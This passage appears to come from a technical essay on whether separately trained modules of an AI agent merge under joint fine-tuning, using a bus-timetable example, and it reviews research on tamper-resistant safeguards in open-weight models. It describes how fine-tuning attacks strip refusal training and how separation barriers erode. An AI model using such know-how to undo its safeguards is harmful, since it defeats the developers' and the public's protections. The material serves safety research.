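| Replace forecasts with ones from random days | The city gets a worse timetable | The choice hardly matters, because the planner now does its own forecasting | Functions |
| Find the weights needed only for the bridge | Most are in the predictor | Many are in the planner | Functions |
| Swap in another accurate predictor | The agent works about as well | The agent gets worse | Functions, through co-adaptation |
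| Train the predictor on shuffled records | The agent can't tell good timetables from bad | Fine-tuning still produces good timetables | Possibly functions, since forecasts no longer have to be informative |
| Change how the agent uses forecasts, then retrain the predictor | Forecasts stay the same | Forecasts shift to suit the new use | Objectives |

A short calculation shows how the last test works. Let $d$ be the real delay and $f$ the forecast, and suppose the developer makes the agent add two minutes to every forecast before using it. If the predictor's own loss is $\tfrac12(f-d)^2$ and the shared loss is $\tfrac12(f+2-d)^2$ with weight $\lambda$, retraining leads to

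$$f=d-\frac{2\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The forecast doesn't change under separate training ($\lambda=0$) and falls by one minute when $\lambda=1$, so the size of the shift measures how much the shared loss controls the predictor. Measuring this shift is close to checking the consequence-invariance that Bengio and colleagues need for their safety proof.

To test whether decisions have merged, the developer has to change something in the city and let the whole agent adapt. For example, the developer might widen the bridge so that extra buses there no longer shorten waiting times. The developer then checks how well the single goal of raising approval predicts the new timetables.

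A single goal might already predict the agent's behaviour before joint fine-tuning, as it does for the actor and critic, so finding the same thing afterwards wouldn't show that fine-tuning caused it. The causal procedure is less informative after joint fine-tuning, because it would tend to treat modules that share a loss as one agent whether or not they coordinate well, as it did with the human and the robot in the assistance game.

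### Weights and training procedures

A stop-gradient exists only in the code that trains an agent. If two companies have identical copies of the bus agent and one deletes the stop-gradient from its training code, the copies still behave identically until somebody trains them. Ablation, masks and replacement would give the same results for both copies, because these tests leave the weights unchanged. The other two tests involve retraining, so their results depend on which company's code the tester uses.

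Separate training beforehand doesn't give the weights lasting protection either. In the earlier calculation, letting in the planner's loss eventually raised the evaluator's score from $t$ to $t+\lambda$. If the score starts exactly right and each step has size $\eta$, then after $n$ steps it is

$$s_n=t+\lambda\left(1-(1-\eta)^n\right)$$

With $\eta=0.01$, the score reaches half of its final error after 69 steps. This doesn't depend on how long the evaluator trained separately.

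Separation in the weights is therefore at best a matter of degree, measured by how much training it takes to undo. A developer could test this by removing the barriers in a copy of the agent, training the copy on a shared loss, and repeating the tests at intervals. The result would apply only to the training method, data and step size the developer tried.

Some forms of separation, such as a narrow interface between modules, are intermediate between separation held in the weights and separation enforced by training code. The interface limits what modules can pass to each other while the agent runs, so deleting a line of training code doesn't remove the limit. But whoever trains the agent next can still widen the interface.

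### Making properties survive fine-tuning

Researchers have studied a related problem in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers may train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can then fine-tune it to comply. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive this fine-tuning.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that later training tends to undo such behaviour because it comes from a small amount of data. They call this tendency "elasticity". Their theorem considers a model trained on a large dataset $D_1$ (such as pretraining text), a small one $D_2$ (such as examples of safe behaviour) and a very small amount of new data. As the new data grows, the model fits both older datasets less well, but its fit to the small one worsens faster, by a factor of roughly

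$$k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data, the safe behaviour would degrade on the order of 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

To test this, they trained language models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but became unsafe faster before the decline levelled off. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It also appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

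These experiments support the idea that models quickly return to earlier behaviour, but the theorem is less convincing as an explanation. It assumes a particular data distribution and treats the model as if it were trained on all the datasets together, whereas the experiments used them one after another. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

Modules built from the same pretrained language model share most of their training, and their separate roles come from a small amount of later data. If elasticity is real, further training of almost any kind might therefore erode those roles first. A bus predictor trained from scratch on years of city records would be less vulnerable, because most of its training is in forecasting.

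In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. They removed documents about certain risky areas of biology from the pretraining data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks.

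O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. According to earlier research that they quote, fine-tuning usually makes only shallow changes to what a model can already do, so a little more training can bring a hidden ability back.

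The same might apply to a module that seems to have lost its function. If the bus predictor's forecasts get worse during joint fine-tuning but recover after a few training steps on its own loss, the fine-tuning probably suppressed its forecasting ability without erasing it.

Filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the prompt. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also warns against treating missing information as a guarantee of tamper resistance.

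Results in this field are difficult to compare because, as *TamperBench* (2026) describes, studies differ in their attacks, assumptions about attackers and measures of success. The paper offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. Developers also rarely publish such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model for which pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests are known to have been reported.

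### Why this is indirect evidence about modules

These studies test whether one network keeps or lacks a particular ability or behaviour, but separation is a relation between several networks and the losses that update them. A predictor could keep all of its forecasting skill while a shared loss gradually trained it to favour forecasts that suit the planner. A test of its knowledge would not detect this change.

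Filtering also has no obvious counterpart for separation. O'Brien and colleagues could exclude knowledge by removing the documents that contained it. A developer could likewise keep riders' ratings out of the predictor's data, so that it starts with no information about what riders like. But once the stop-gradient is gone, the shared loss provides a direction for updating the predictor at every step, so leaving out the ratings might slow merging but wouldn't stop it.

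The studies also test against outsiders with limited resources, but an agent's own developers are the people most likely to merge its modules. The strongest attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the number O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model. A company fine-tuning its agent for better performance could use far more, and could keep training until the barrier had no effect.
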